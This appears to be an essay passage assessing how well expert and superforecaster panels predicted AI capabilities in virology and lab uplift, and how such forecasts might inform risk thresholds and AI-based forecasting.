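Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. By April 2025, months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. A government that timed its safeguards to these forecasts would have been at least five years late.

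The risk estimates are rough. The median expert assigned a slightly higher risk to passing a test than to enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus, though passing a test should presumably be less alarming.

The figures can be used to check whether experts later changed their minds as they had said they would. Someone who shared the median estimates should move from 0.3% to 1.5% on learning that a model had passed the test.

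The institute doesn't appear to have asked the same experts again. But when it surveyed a different group several months after o3's result, the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. Passing the test may have mattered less than the first group had expected, but developers had also strengthened their safeguards by then, and the second group included more generalists. Without follow-up answers from the first group, nobody can separate these explanations.

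### What a laboratory trial changed

The second group forecast the results of a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks, including three core tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

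| Novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five successful novices without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helped somewhat. But it makes the median forecast of 27% very unlikely, since four successes among about 77 people imply a true rate below roughly 13%.

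Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Either result alone would have been misleading about their bias. Developers' biological thresholds are mostly about helping people with little training, so the laboratory trial is closer to what those thresholds describe, but it used models that are now well over a year old.

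Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of their first estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, but their second estimates were noticeably closer together.

This is good evidence that a panel can reach closer agreement within a few months of a relevant experiment. It is weaker evidence that the experiment persuaded the panel's members, because seeing everyone else's answers could have had the same effect. Parry and colleagues could have separated the two influences by showing some participants only the experiment's results.

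### Setting thresholds by expert opinion

These results suggest that panels should help choose thresholds but not decide when a model has reached one. Experts can estimate how much a given AI capability would increase risk, but their forecasts of when it will arrive are a poor substitute for testing models, as the o3 result showed. Organizers can avoid some of these errors by testing the latest models before sending out the survey.

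A panel could also identify test results that would tell people very little. In a pilot study, METR (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters would learn little about the chance of much faster AI progress if AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. Many already expected models to reach the top of that test by 2027. Forecasts cited in the International AI Safety Report showed that success on month-long research projects would matter much more, at least to superforecasters. A developer would do better to base a threshold for automated research on the longer projects, though they are harder to run.

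The panel already includes one threshold that depends entirely on opinion. In the eighth wave, the institute asked experts for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance at 80% and expected the vote to succeed by 2050 if it succeeded at all.

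A majority vote would give a clear answer, but probably late. The definition covers every non-physical occupation, so panel members could spend years arguing about a few that AI hadn't mastered. A government that needs warning could instead look at the early end of the forecasts. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the agreement would come by 2039, 11 years before the central date of 2050.

Even that date could be too late if the panel underestimates the pace of progress in general as much as it did for programming and time horizons. The organizers could keep a public record of how early or late the panel's past dates were, so that officials could adjust for the usual error.

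### Who answers, and what the median hides

People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 potential members in the four fields, and 280 of them completed at least one survey. About 11% of the policy specialists took part, but only 3.5% of the people in industry did. The organizers give more weight to underrepresented kinds of experts, and this did not change their main findings. Forecasts also differed little between fields, so having too many policy specialists probably has little effect on the results.

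Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Researchers who have used an unreleased model know more about the next year of AI progress than most economists do, but confidentiality may prevent them from answering or from using what they know. The panel could therefore be a fair sample of prominent experts and still lack the most useful evidence.

The panel's results show how a median can conceal opposing views. Experts forecast what share of sales from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median answer was 25%, though a quarter of experts said more than half and another quarter said less than 10%. The institute publishes these quartiles, but readers would need a chart of every answer to see whether the experts form two clusters or spread out evenly.

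### Two misleading summaries

The institute asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Gizmodo presented the figure as the odds experts gave to technology leaders' predictions. But an expert could answer 23% without seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress would be borderline, and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, would give that answer. So might someone who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected its wording.

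In February 2026 the institute published forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group". The institute does not appear to have answered a complaint from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.

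Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many forecasters who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little. Some pointed out that the human score came from a single round in 2024 and that many questions favoured quick access to data. Others noted that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually succeed by luck. The full report included these doubts, but the blog post left out the details.

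The complaint is fair about the word "bullish" but somewhat overstated, because the blog post did mention that the milestone's significance was debated. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in showing that superforecasters are hard to replace. The institute could prevent such misunderstandings by asking forecasters, along with each date, how much reaching the milestone would change their view of AI. Setting a capability threshold requires both answers, because an early date is no reason for alarm if the forecasters think the test is poor.

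### AI systems as forecasters

The dispute resumed in July, when the institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the 2024 superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although their method depends on discussion and updating. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in the autumn.

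Newer evidence weakens the objection about outdated human scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same current questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. A year earlier, they had won by about 20 points per question.

AI forecasters could make a panel much faster. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate catastrophic risks in close to real time (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

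A hundred AI forecasts may contain much less independent judgment than a hundred human ones, because the models learn from much of the same text. They may also copy one another's sources. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly with the market prices it was shown. In a dispute over a threshold, some of the AI forecasters could be made by the company whose model is in question. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how well AI makes conditional forecasts, such as how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if a model passed a virology test.
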